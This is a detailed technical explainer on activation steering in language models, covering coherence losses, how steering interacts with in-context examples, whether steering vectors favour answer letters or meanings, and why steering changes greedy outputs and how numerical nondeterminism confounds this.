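A steered model can have low loss on existing text and still write poorly, because each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next one. When Turner and colleagues steered Llama 3 to continue negative film reviews positively, the success rate rose from 42% to 67%, but the perplexity of the continuations, measured with another model, rose from 6.1 to 15.2. With OPT, an older model, success rose from 45% to 56% and perplexity from 9.4 to 21.

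At extreme strengths, the text can stay on topic while everything else breaks down. At α = 100, Turner and colleagues' wedding vector produced broken sentences that kept repeating "my wedding" and "the wedding". One would expect this as α·v crowds out the information from the prompt that the model needs for grammar. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Stickland and colleagues in which strong steering did about as much damage as halving the model's training compute.

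Larger and newer models have the same problem. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen 3.6 (27 billion) to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. In Llama, adding a fixed vector worked best for compassion at layer 29 of 80. Beyond layer 30, high strengths severely reduced the text's coherence.

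They compared this fixed addition with two methods that adjust it for each token. Both measure how far the activation already points along the steering direction d, which has length one. If this value, ρ, is above a threshold m, they leave the activation alone. Otherwise, one method moves it to a chosen target value:

h′ = h + (target − ρ)·d

The other adds 2α·(m − ρ)·d, so that activations far below the threshold move a long way and those just below it hardly move.

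At their best settings, all three methods restored much of the honesty and compassion, scoring 62 to 78 out of 100, but they differed more in their side effects. Fixed addition reduced general capabilities the most and led to the most repetition in long conversations. The target method also reduced capabilities in one case, when it steered Llama towards honesty. The two adaptive methods may do less damage because they avoid the overshoot that a fixed α can cause in activations that already show the desired trait.

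### How steering combines with examples in the prompt

The context determines how much steering it takes to change the model's most likely answer. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) measured this by varying the steering strength and the number of examples in the prompt together. A model tends to continue a behaviour once the prompt contains enough examples of it, and the switch is often sudden.

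Their explanation uses Bayes' rule, by which the log-odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence are its prior log-odds plus the strength of the evidence. The hypothesis here is that the text comes from a certain persona. Examples in the prompt add evidence for the persona, and steering shifts its prior log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt. With N examples, this gives

log-odds of the persona = b + a·α + γ·N^κ

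where b is the starting point without steering or examples, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ sets the strength of the evidence. The exponent κ is below one, so each further example adds less than the one before. The steering term assumes that the log-odds depend linearly on the activation, as in the linear readout.

An invented set of values shows how the two influences interact. Let b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and κ = ½. The persona becomes more likely than not when the sum passes zero:

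| α | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| −1 | 64 |
| 0 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 |

With 16 examples in the prompt, raising α from 0 to 2 increases the persona's probability from 0.12 to 0.88. With no examples, the same change increases it only from 0.002 to 0.12. A small change in α therefore has a large effect near the transition from low to high probability and hardly any effect far from it.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation with five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. The answer that fitted the persona was "Yes" for half of them and "No" for the rest. The researchers made a difference-of-means vector for each persona and added it at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. They tested 25 numbers of examples, from 0 to 128, with 100 random sets of examples for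 each number. At each steering strength, they recorded the average probability of the answer that fitted the persona.

For each persona, they fitted the four constants to a grid of 725 such averages, covering 29 strengths. To test the predictions, they repeatedly left out a few neighbouring strengths, fitted the constants to the rest, and predicted the missing values. The correlation with the actual probabilities averaged 0.98. It was 0.98 in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.97 in Gemma 2 9B. These figures make the predictions look somewhat better than they are, because in much of the grid the probability is close to one and easy to predict. The number of examples at the transition is harder to predict, but the correlation was still 0.97 in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma, and 0.91 in Qwen.

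The equation also worked outside this set of personas. For traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87. In a task where the examples taught the model to swap the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative", it was 0.96.

The good fit supports the claim that steering and examples add up on the log-odds scale. It is weaker evidence that steering changes the model's prior beliefs, because a constant amount of extra evidence would give the same equation. The equation also describes averages over many sets of examples, and it fits individual prompts less well. All the vectors were differences of means, and each experiment contrasted only two alternatives, such as a persona and its absence. Steering had no clear effect in another small model, phi-4-mini, possibly because the vectors didn't capture the behaviour.

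The equation holds only for a limited range of strengths. In Llama 3.1 8B, the range was about −3 to 3 for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilistic personas. Outside these ranges, the probability of the persona's answer moved towards 0.5, even with many examples in the prompt. This may be because the logits no longer depend on the prompt in the large-α limit, so the model gives "Yes" the same probability q for every question. Since "Yes" is the persona's answer to half of the questions, the average probability of the persona's answer is then ½·q + ½·(1 − q), which equals 0.5 for any q.

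## Whether steering favours a meaning or particular tokens

Many steering experiments use multiple-choice questions and count a vector as successful if it raises the logit of the intended answer's letter. Suppose "A" stands for "taboo" and "C" for "expected" in every question used to make a vector. The vector might move the model's judgement from "taboo" towards "expected", or it might favour the letter "C" whatever it stands for. Either effect would raise the logit of "C" relative to "A", so a test with the same lettering would count both as successes. In the simplified model of what a contrastive vector contains, the letter is part of k, the unintended difference that all the pairs share.

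### Reassigning the letters

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, kept the steering vector fixed and changed what the letters stand for. If "expected" moves from "C" to "A", a vector that favours the meaning should make "A" more likely, while one that favours the letter should still make "C" more likely.

Their main dataset, NormBank, labels everyday behaviour as taboo, normal or expected depending on the circumstances. Cooking on a boat is expected of a chef and taboo for an engineer. They made a difference-of-means vector for each of the three pairs of labels, using up to 2,048 pairs of scenarios. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model gives its letter, and later added the vector at the same position. They did both at a layer about three quarters of the way through each of four models with 7 to 9 billion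 parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families.

They then measured how much steering changed the log-odds of the target against the label it was contrasted with. They calculated this once for the letters that originally stood for the two labels and once for the letters that stood for them in the new question. The figures are averages over the models and pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length:

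| What A, B and C stand for | Effect on the original letter | Effect on the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The vectors look very effective on the original questions, since a rise of 4.63 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 100. After reassignment, steering still raised the original letter by at least 3.00, but in two cases it made the intended label less likely relative to the alternative.

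We can roughly estimate how much of the original effect comes from the letter by assuming that each letter's logit shift is the sum of a part that depends on the letter and a part that depends on the label it currently stands for. Over all six assignments, every label falls on every letter equally often, so the label part cancels out of the first column's average and the letter part cancels out of the second's. These averages are 3.6 and 1.0. Their sum, 4.6, is very close to the measured 4.63, so the assumption fits well. On this estimate, the letter accounts for nearly four fifths of the original effect.

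In these questions "C" was always on the third line, so the vector might have favoured the line instead of the letter. Gao and colleagues therefore ran a larger test that also varied the order of the lines and replaced the letters with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3. They counted "Z" and "3" as the counterparts of "C", and so on:

| Model | Original letter or counterpart | Intended label | Original line |
|---|---|---|---|
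| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.55 | 2.20 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.02 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.35 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The letter mattered more than the line in every model, and more than the meaning in every model except Qwen. The effect was also much weaker with new symbols, falling in Mistral from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with 1/2/3. Most of the effect is therefore specific to the letters used to make the vector.

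Without steering, the models classified only 47% to 51% of the scenarios correctly, and guessing would give 33%. A model that can't tell which label applies might also respond poorly to a vector for that label. But when Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs that a model classified correctly under all six assignments, the letter effect was still larger on average than the label effect.

### Which part of the vector moves the letters

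Whether steering favours a meaning or a token should depend on the layer where the vector is added. If the software adds α·v just before the unembedding, the logit of "C" changes by α·(w_C·v), ignoring normalisation. This change doesn't depend on what "C" stands for in the prompt, so steering at this point can only favour the letter. For steering to favour the meaning, the software has to add the vector earlier, so that later layers can combine it with the list of options.

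The measurements are consistent with this. Gao and colleagues rescaled the vectors to the same length and compared four depths, this time measuring differences in probability instead of log-odds. The label effect was larger than the letter effect by 0.06 halfway through the network, but the letter effect was larger by 0.24 at three quarters of the depth.

To find out which part of a vector moves the letters, they used gradients. For two letters a and b, the gradient

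g = ∇_h (z_a − z_b)

gives the rate at which the logit difference changes with each coordinate of the residual stream h at the steering layer. For small α, steering changes the difference by about α·(g·v). After the last layer, and without normalisation, g is simply w_a − w_b. At an earlier layer it also includes the responses of the remaining layers, so it varies with the prompt. The procedure has four steps:

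1. Compute g for each pair of letters on a sample of training prompts.
2. Scale every gradient to length one and stack them as the rows of a matrix.
3. Use singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the rows, and keep enough of these directions to capture at least 90% of the squared length of gradients from other prompts. This took 4 to 16 directions, depending on the model.
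4. Split v into the part that lies in the space of these directions and the remainder.

If the columns of U are the directions kept, the two parts are

v∥ = U·Uᵀ·v and v⊥ = v − v∥

The first part contained only 15.4% of the vector's squared length, but adding it alone kept 96.3% of the letter effect. The remainder, with 84.6% of the squared length, kept 1.0%. A random vector would have less than 0.5% of its squared length in so few directions.

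Some of this follows from the method, since a small step perpendicular to a gradient leaves the logit difference unchanged. The more informative result is that a handful of directions was enough for many different prompts, which means that much the same directions affect the letters whatever the scenario. The remainder of the vector raised the intended label's probability by only 0.006 by itself, compared with 0.018 for the whole vector, so it wasn't a hidden vector for the meaning either.

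Gao and colleagues also steered with the difference between the two letters' unembedding rows, such as w_C − w_A, rescaled to the length of the contrastive vector. This direction contains no information about social norms, but it produced 71% of the contrastive vector's letter effect. The average gradient produced almost twice the contrastive vector's effect. A good score on the original questions could therefore come from a vector unrelated to the judgement.

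### Where the meaning wins

Keeping each label on one letter while making the vector is a severe test, so Gao and colleagues also made a vector under each of the six assignments of labels to letters, averaged the six and rescaled the average to the original length. With this balanced vector, the label effect overtook the letter effect in Llama and Gemma, and in Mistral the letter's lead shrank from 1.67 to 0.17. The balanced vector had a smaller effect than the original vector on the original questions (1.26 instead of 4.62), but a larger one when the model had to answer with the label itself, such as "taboo" (3.91 instead of 2.85).

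The vectors that Panickssery and colleagues published for Llama 2 also still worked after Gao and colleagues swapped the letters of the two answers. The hallucination and refusal vectors kept 94% to 110% of their effect.

Results on other datasets were mixed. In MNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The letter effect was larger than the label effect under all five reassignments in Gemma, Llama and Mistral, but smaller under all five in Qwen. Qwen was often the most accurate of the four without steering, which may have contributed to its larger label effect, but Gemma was also well above chance and still had a larger letter effect.

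On Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether an action is bad, ok or good, the average label effect was larger under every reassignment. This may be due to the experimental setup rather than the task. For three of the four models, the researchers steered near the middle of the network on this dataset instead of at three quarters of its depth, and steering at the middle also favoured the meaning most on NormBank. The steering strength and the prompts differed too.

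Balancing the letters doesn't remove every bias. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues assigned the letters at random when they made their vectors, yet the vectors' effect still depended on which letter marked the intended answer. The corrigibility vector worked better when that letter was "B", and the vector for a model's awareness of being a language model worked better when it was "A". The simplified model predicts no such difference, because an even split cancels the letter's own contribution to v. The same vector apparently affects the later layers differently depending on how the question presents the answers.

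### Prompts that move the wrong way

An average logit shift can also hide large differences between prompts. Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model. For each prompt, they measured the logit difference between the intended and the opposite answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line to logit difference against strength. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the prompts, which means that steering shifted their logits towards the opposite answer.

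The letters, and whether the intended answer was "Yes" or "No", explained much of the variation in some datasets but little in others. Datasets that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in the other.

Braun found a similar pattern in Llama 2 on 36 of these datasets. Steering moved about a third of the prompts the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Two geometric properties of the activations helped predict where this would happen.

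One, as noted earlier, is how closely the activation differences agree in direction. The length of v reflects this agreement. Write Δᵢ for the difference from pair i and θᵢ for its angle with v. Since v is the average of these differences, its length is

‖v‖ = average of ‖Δᵢ‖·cos θᵢ

Differences that point in conflicting directions partly cancel and leave a short vector. In the datasets that were easiest to steer, the differences were on average about twice as long as v, which corresponds to an average cosine with v of about 0.5 if they have similar lengths. In the hardest datasets they were more than four times as long, which corresponds to an average cosine below 0.25. A shorter vector explains part of the weaker effect at a fixed α. It doesn't explain why steering moved some prompts the wrong way, because lengthening the vector shouldn't reverse a small effect.

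The other property is how well the positive and negative activations separate along v. Braun projected both sets onto v and calculated the distance between their averages relative to their spread:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½·(var₊ + var₋))

Steering had larger effects and moved fewer prompts the wrong way in datasets with a larger d′. If the positive and negative activations overlap heavily, some negative ones already lie further along v than some positive ones, so adding the same vector to all of them is unlikely to work well for each.

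Researchers can calculate both properties with little effort before they steer anything, and use them as a warning sign. High agreement doesn't guarantee effective steering, though. When Braun added instructions or worked examples to the contrasting prompts, the activation differences agreed much more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no better on average. This is probably because the differences then shared the effect of the added text, which increases k without improving the representation of the behaviour. A fixed answer letter could raise agreement in the same way. Braun tested only one model, and only on multiple-choice questions.

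### From answer letters to written text

A vector that follows the meaning of a multiple-choice answer still may not change what the model writes. Gao and colleagues compared how three vectors published by Panickssery and colleagues affected answer letters and free-form answers. Two Llama 2 models generated the free-form answers by greedy decoding. Three newer language models then scored these answers from 0 to 10 for the behaviour each vector targeted, and their combined scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 180.

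| Behaviour | Change in log-odds, multiple choice | Change in score, written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | +3.3 | +1.6 |
| Refusal | +3.3 | −0.1 |
| Sycophancy | −0.5 | +1.1 |

The refusal vector strongly favoured the letter of the refusing answer but didn't make the written answers refuse more. One of the three judges recorded no change in refusal, so these questions may have left little room for change. The sycophancy vector showed the opposite pattern, as in the original study. The two models also differed in ways the averages don't show. Nearly all of the increase in hallucination came from the 13-billion-parameter model, and most of the increase in sycophancy came from the 7-billion-parameter one.

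A measured logit shift shows that steering changed the relative scores of particular tokens in a particular kind of prompt. To claim that steering acts on meaning, researchers need to show that the effect persists when different tokens express the same meaning. Gao and colleagues recommend judging control over the model's written text separately, by examining that text. Whether steering acts on meaning or tokens matters less if the only goal is a better result, since even a last-layer vector that mainly made the opening token "To" more likely improved accuracy on math problems.

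The most extensive test on longer text is *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025), which steered summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers in thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each vector came from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in one property. Steering changed the topic, sentiment and readability of the summaries in all the models. In the smallest Llama model, the average sentiment of news summaries rose from −0.08 to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. Asking for an optimistic summary in the prompt raised it to 0.27.

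Toxicity barely changed until the steering strength reached about 2, and by then the text had deteriorated badly. The researchers attribute the weak effect below that strength to the models' safety training. Combining the vector with a prompt that asked for toxic language increased toxicity at moderate strengths.

These results show that steering can change a whole text, but they don't fully establish whether it favours a meaning or particular words. One of the two sentiment measures scores a summary by looking up its words in a list, so the score would rise even if steering only made positive words more frequent. The other measure uses a trained classifier and gave similar results, but a classifier may also respond to individual words.

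At strengths above 2, the models began to generate made-up facts that fitted the direction of steering, more often with sentiment than with readability. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector. This repetition is expected as the logits approach W·Norm(v), which favours the same tokens regardless of the article's content. The larger models stayed coherent at strengths that badly damaged the output of the smaller ones.

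## Why steering still works under greedy decoding

Steering acts during the forward pass, which produces the logits. Greedy decoding still runs the forward pass, but then picks the token with the highest logit instead of drawing one at random. Steering therefore changes the chosen token whenever it changes which logit is highest. It doesn't need sampling to have an effect, although describing it as making certain words "more likely" can suggest that it does.

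### From a low temperature to a single choice

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_max/T), where z_max is the highest logit, gives

p(t) = exp(−(z_max − z_t)/T) / Σ exp(−(z_max − z_u)/T)

The exponent for the leading token is zero at every temperature, so its term is always 1. For every other token the exponent is negative, and it falls without limit as T approaches zero, so the term vanishes. The leading token's probability therefore approaches 1. (Two tokens tied for the lead would each approach ½.)

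In the three-token example without steering, "terrible" has a probability of 0.63 at T = 1, 0.84 at T = 0.5 and 0.99995 at T = 0.1. At α = 1 the logits of "terrible" and "lovely" swap, so these become the probabilities of "lovely". At T = 0 the software picks the token with the highest logit.

Sampling divides the logits by the temperature after steering has changed them. Lowering the temperature magnifies the logit shift and the original margin by the same factor, so it can't cancel the effect of steering.

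### The strength at which the top token changes

Suppose that token a leads token b, and that steering adds s_a and s_b to their logits per unit of α, as it does just before the unembedding if there is no normalisation. The margin at strength α is then

z_a(0) − z_b(0) − α·(s_b − s_a)

If s_b is larger than s_a, the margin reaches zero at

α* = (z_a(0) − z_b(0)) / (s_b − s_a)

Above this threshold, b has the higher logit. In the example, "terrible" leads "lovely" by 1 and the difference in their shifts is 2, so α* is 0.5. In the more negative context, where the logits are 5, −1 and 1, the margin is 6 and α* is 3.

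The log-odds of "lovely" against "terrible" are (2α − 1)/T, so they rise by 2/T for each unit of α. A low temperature makes the change from one word to the other more abrupt without moving the point at which it happens. The table gives the probability of "lovely":

| α | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | below 0.001 | "terrible" |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.12 | "terrible" |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.50 | tie |
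| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.88 | "lovely" |
| 1 | 0.63 | above 0.999 | "lovely" |

At T = 0.1, "terrible" has a probability of 0.88 at α = 0.4, and "lovely" has the same probability at α = 0.6. Moving the odds of "lovely" over "terrible" from 1:9 to 9:1 raises the log-odds by about 4.4, which takes an increase in α of about 2.2·T. That increase is 2.2 at T = 1, 0.22 at T = 0.1, and zero under greedy decoding.

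When several tokens could overtake the current top token, the one with the lowest threshold does so first. "Okay" would overtake "terrible" at α = 1.5, but by then "lovely" has a much higher logit than either. Greedy decoding therefore never picks "okay" at any strength, even though its probability at T = 1 rises until α = 0.5. As α increases, each new top token has a larger shift than the one before, so a single vector can bring only some of the vocabulary to the top. At extreme strengths, the logits approach W·Norm(v), so the same token ranks first at every step and greedy decoding would repeat it indefinitely.

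A vector added in a middle layer doesn't usually shift the logits in proportion to α, so the formula for α* no longer applies. Token b still overtakes token a once b's logit has risen, relative to a's, by more than the original margin between them. In the earlier variant of the example, where an MLP responds to the vector, "lovely" overtakes "terrible" at α = 0.25.

### Why the final normalisation can't change the winner

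RMSNorm rescales every logit by the same positive number, so it can't change their order. If one sets the two steered logits equal, the divisor r(α) cancels, which leaves

α* = (w_a − w_b)·(γ ⊙ h) / (w_b − w_a)·(γ ⊙ v)

In the more negative context, normalisation reduces the increase in log-odds at α = 1 from 2 to 0.52. But "lovely" still overtakes "terrible" at α = 3, as it does without normalisation.

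This result has two limits. First, if the model uses LayerNorm with a learned constant, or adds a learned constant to each token's logit, the rescaling doesn't apply to part of each logit, so the length of the vector can affect which token has the highest logit. Second, the result covers only vectors added after the last layer. If a vector is added earlier, normalisation changes what the later layers compute, which can change how the tokens rank.

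### Tokens that can never win

Some tokens may be impossible to produce by greedy decoding, however strong the steering. Suppose that a token's unembedding row is a weighted average of other tokens' rows, with positive weights λᵢ that sum to one. Its logit is then the same weighted average of their logits:

z_c = Σ λᵢ·zᵢ ≤ max zᵢ

If a token's row is an average of other tokens' rows, its logit is the same average of their logits, so it can tie for first place at best. For example, if the row for "okay" were (0, 1), halfway between the rows for "terrible" and "lovely", its logit would always lie halfway between theirs. Steering at any layer changes the final vector but not the rows, so it can't put the token alone in first place. Even LM-Steer, which does change the rows, applies the same matrix to all of them and preserves the averages.

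Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 models for tokens that no final vector can make the most probable. For each token, they first used a fast procedure to look for a vector that would make it the most probable. If that failed, they used a slower exact method that either found such a vector or proved that none existed. They found no such tokens in any of the seven language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT. Thirteen of the 143 translation models had some, mostly single characters and garbled strings.

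These models are older than the ones in most steering experiments. Current vocabularies are often larger, but current models also have much wider final vectors, which makes impossible tokens less likely. In tests with random rows for 10,000 tokens, Grivas and colleagues expected no impossible tokens once the width exceeded 30, and widths today are in the thousands. A more practical limit is that they allowed almost any final vector, so a token that can win in principle may still need a vector that neither the model nor a reasonable amount of steering ever produces.

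### What greedy decoding hides

A logit shift that is too small to close the margin between two tokens does not change the greedy choice. At α = 1 in the more negative context, steering multiplies the odds of "lovely" against "terrible" by 7.4 (leaving out normalisation), but the greedy choice is still "terrible". Comparing only the steered and unsteered texts would miss this effect. When the top two tokens are nearly tied, even a tiny shift can change the text.

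Cheng and colleagues traced refusal steering with a logit gap that is zero wherever the steered and unsteered models would pick the same token, so they left those positions out. Their finding that about 10% of the connections carry most of the effect therefore describes the positions where steering changed the greedy choice. Steering may still have moved the logits at the other positions.

Greedy results averaged over many prompts usually look gradual, although the choice at any one step is all-or-nothing. Each prompt has its own margin and therefore its own threshold, and the share of prompts with a changed token at strength α is the share whose threshold lies below α. Suppose that five prompts have margins of 0.2, 1, 2, 4 and 6, and that steering closes each margin by 2 per unit of α:

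| α | Thresholds passed | Share of prompts changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.1, 0.5 | 40% |
| 1.5 | 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 60% |
| 2.5 | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 | 80% |
| 3.5 | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 | 100% |

With hundreds of prompts, the steps would merge into a smooth curve even without sampling. The curve would show how the thresholds vary across the prompts.

### Steering tense and aspect

In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues used greedy decoding for their main experiments to compare steered and unsteered text directly. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to change verb tense (past, present or future) and aspect, which distinguishes "she drives" from "she is driving" and "she has driven". They computed their vectors with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the average activation for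 a tense or aspect according to how much its activations vary in each direction. They added a vector at the last token position at every generation step.

In one task, Llama and Qwen responded to 83 differently worded requests for a sentence on any subject. Classifiers trained on the models' activations labelled the tense and aspect of each output, and broken or repetitive text counted as a failure. Steering produced the intended tense in 94% of cases for Llama and 96% for Qwen, and the intended aspect in 66% for Llama and 51% for Qwen. These are the best results from a search over layers and steering strengths, so they probably overstate what a single setting chosen in advance would achieve.

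Two other tasks gave the model worked examples. One required it to repeat a sentence word for word, and the other to make a specified change to the sentence's tense or aspect. Success rates on these tasks ranged from 18% to 73%. Examples that point to a different verb form should widen the margin that steering has to overcome, and some of the best strengths fit this explanation. For tense, the best α rose from 5 for free sentences to 15 for repetition in Llama, and from 100 to 200 in Qwen. But the best layers also differed, and the best α for Llama's other example-based task was again 5.

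Klerings and colleagues also tried nucleus sampling at a temperature of 0.7 to see whether it would reduce broken text. They found no consistent effect on steering success or the rate of broken text. They give no figures for this test, so it supports only the broad conclusion that steering worked under both greedy decoding and nucleus sampling.

### How one changed token alters the rest

Once the steered and unsteered runs pick different tokens, they continue different texts, so all later margins may differ too, even if steering stops immediately after the first change.

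The timing of the addition matters for the same reason. In one of Klerings and colleagues' examples, Llama had to repeat "It is snowing." while they added a vector for the past tense at different points:

| Where they added the vector | Output |
|---|---|
| At the generated "It" | "It was snowing." |
| At the generated "is" | "It is snowing." |
| At all the generated verb tokens | "It is snowing." |
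| At the final position throughout generation | "It was a day…" |

The forward pass at "It" produces the logits for the verb, so a vector added there can replace "is" with "was". A vector added at "is" can affect only the words that follow, and "snowing" presumably has a large margin because the model is copying. With continued steering, the text diverged from the original sentence. This comparison covered only three examples per task, but steering just before the verb generally worked best.

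Steering the tense can also change the topic. When asked for one sentence, the unsteered Llama model wrote about a policy on background checks for employees. Steered towards the past, it wrote about a sunny wedding day, and towards the present, about a 25-year-old student. Much of this difference may arise because a different opening word leads to a different sentence. But steering continued at every later step, so the examples don't separate the effect of the first changed word from the effect of the vector on the words after it.

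Sinii and colleagues tested the effect of the opening token "To" on its own by adding it to the start of math solutions and having the Qwen model continue without steering. This raised accuracy about as much under greedy decoding as under sampling, so one token was enough to change the outcome of many solutions.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the token "Step" worked better under greedy decoding than adding the last-layer vector that favours it. The vector raised accuracy by 3 percentage points under sampling but barely changed it under greedy decoding, where it was 21.6% with steering and 21.5% without. One suggested explanation is that the vector interferes with later steps, because a vector added after the last layer can't adapt to its position in the text. So a vector can help under sampling but not under greedy decoding, even though both use the same steered logits for a given text.

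### Greedy decoding and sampling on math problems

The most detailed comparison of the two decoding rules comes from the same study. Sinii and colleagues trained their vectors with sampling at T = 1, then tested them with both sampling and greedy decoding. The Qwen model's average accuracy on the six sets of problems was as follows:

| Model | Sampling at T = 1 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 14.3% | 24.8% |
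| Vector at the last layer only | 29.4% | 38.7% |
| Best vector at a single layer | 40.1% | 43.9% |
| Vectors at all layers, trained together | 42.9% | 42.6% |
| Full training of all the weights | 43.8% | 46.0% |

Steering with vectors at all layers added 28.6 percentage points under sampling but 17.8 under greedy decoding, because greedy decoding alone had already improved the unsteered model. A vector that only widened the existing margins between tokens would improve sampled answers by making poor tokens rarer, but it would not change greedy answers. The greedy gains therefore show that steering changed which token was most probable.

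When sampling at T = 1, no single-layer vector performed as well as steering all layers, but under greedy decoding four of them did slightly better. Sinii and colleagues attribute this to entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread over the vocabulary. They think single-layer vectors act on the right mechanisms but don't concentrate the probabilities enough.

The three-token example shows how this could work. At α = 0.6, "lovely" has the highest probability, so greedy decoding always picks it, but sampling at T = 1 picks it only 46% of the time. In a long solution, even rare mistakes add up. If each of 500 tokens had an independent 1-in-500 chance of ruining the solution, sampling would ruin about 63% of solutions. Steering at all layers scored about the same under greedy decoding and sampling, as expected if it already made the leading tokens much more probable than the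 rest.

The explanation is plausible, but the accuracies alone don't establish it. The best single layer is the one of 28 that scored highest on these same problems, so its 1.3-point lead over steering at all layers may be partly luck. Two of the six sets contain only 30 problems each, so one more correct answer in either raises the overall average by more than half a point.

The Llama results are inconclusive. Several single-layer vectors again appear to match steering at all layers under greedy decoding, but the greedy scores listed for steering at all layers probably reflect a copying mistake. They are identical to the sampled scores on every set of problems, including the margins of error.

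### Why temperature zero isn't always repeatable

Sinii and colleagues' greedy scores also varied between repeated evaluations, by up to about 0.6 points in the Qwen averages. Strictly deterministic decoding would give the same score each time. Sinii and colleagues don't explain the variation, but numerical rounding is a likely cause.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In an extreme example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A forward pass contains a vast number of additions, and the graphics processor may group them differently depending on the batch size, the number of requests it handles together. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so two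 identical requests can produce slightly different logits.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and got 80 different outputs. All matched for the first 102 tokens and began to diverge at the 103rd. After the company replaced the relevant operations with versions that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

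A rounding error changes the greedy choice under the same condition as steering does. If e_a and e_b are the errors in the logits of the leader and its rival, the rival wins when

e_b − e_a > z_a − z_b

Du (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found this pattern by running models in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, on the same hardware. Across six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters and three benchmarks, between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different greedy outputs in the two formats. Whether the token changed at a given step depended mainly on the margin between the top two tokens relative to the difference between their errors. The size of the error that had built up over the layers didn't distinguish steps where the token changed from steps where it didn't. After one token changed, the rest of the text often diverged too.

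Higher precision makes such changes much rarer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on math problems in several hardware and software configurations. Under greedy decoding, the model's outputs diverged between configurations on more than 90% of the problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32.

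A difference between one steered text and one unsteered text is therefore weak evidence that the vector caused it, especially when the vector is weak and the text is long. Researchers need to know how often two unsteered runs would have diverged anyway. The simplest control is to run the steering code with α = 0 and the same precision, hardware, software and batch size as the steered run. If the two runs can't share a batch size, the order-preserving operations remove that source of variation but run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, a program for running language models, compared with 61.5% for the original version by Thinking Machines Lab.

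Comparing the logits on identical text is a more sensitive test because it measures the shift even where the top token stays the same. Researchers can then compare that shift with the variation between unsteered runs. Rounding is also unlikely to favour one behaviour consistently. It could explain why a particular sentence changed, but it is unlikely to explain why more than 90% of sentences came out in the intended tense.

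## How steering differs from temperature, top-p and token biases

The table compares steering with six controls that act on logits or probabilities after the network has produced them:

| Control | Where it acts | Can it change the order of tokens? | Does it depend on context? | Does it alter internal states that later tokens read? | Under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | logits | no | no | no | no effect |
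| Top-k | probabilities | no, it only removes the lowest | only through the ranking | no | no effect |
| Top-p | probabilities | no, it only removes the lowest | yes, the number it keeps varies | no | no effect |
| Repetition penalty | logits | yes | only on which tokens have appeared | no | can change the token |
| Fixed bias per token | logits | yes | no | no | can change the token |
| Combining models' logits | logits | yes | yes | no | can change the token |
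| Steering | residual stream | yes | usually | yes, unless added after the last layer | can change the token |

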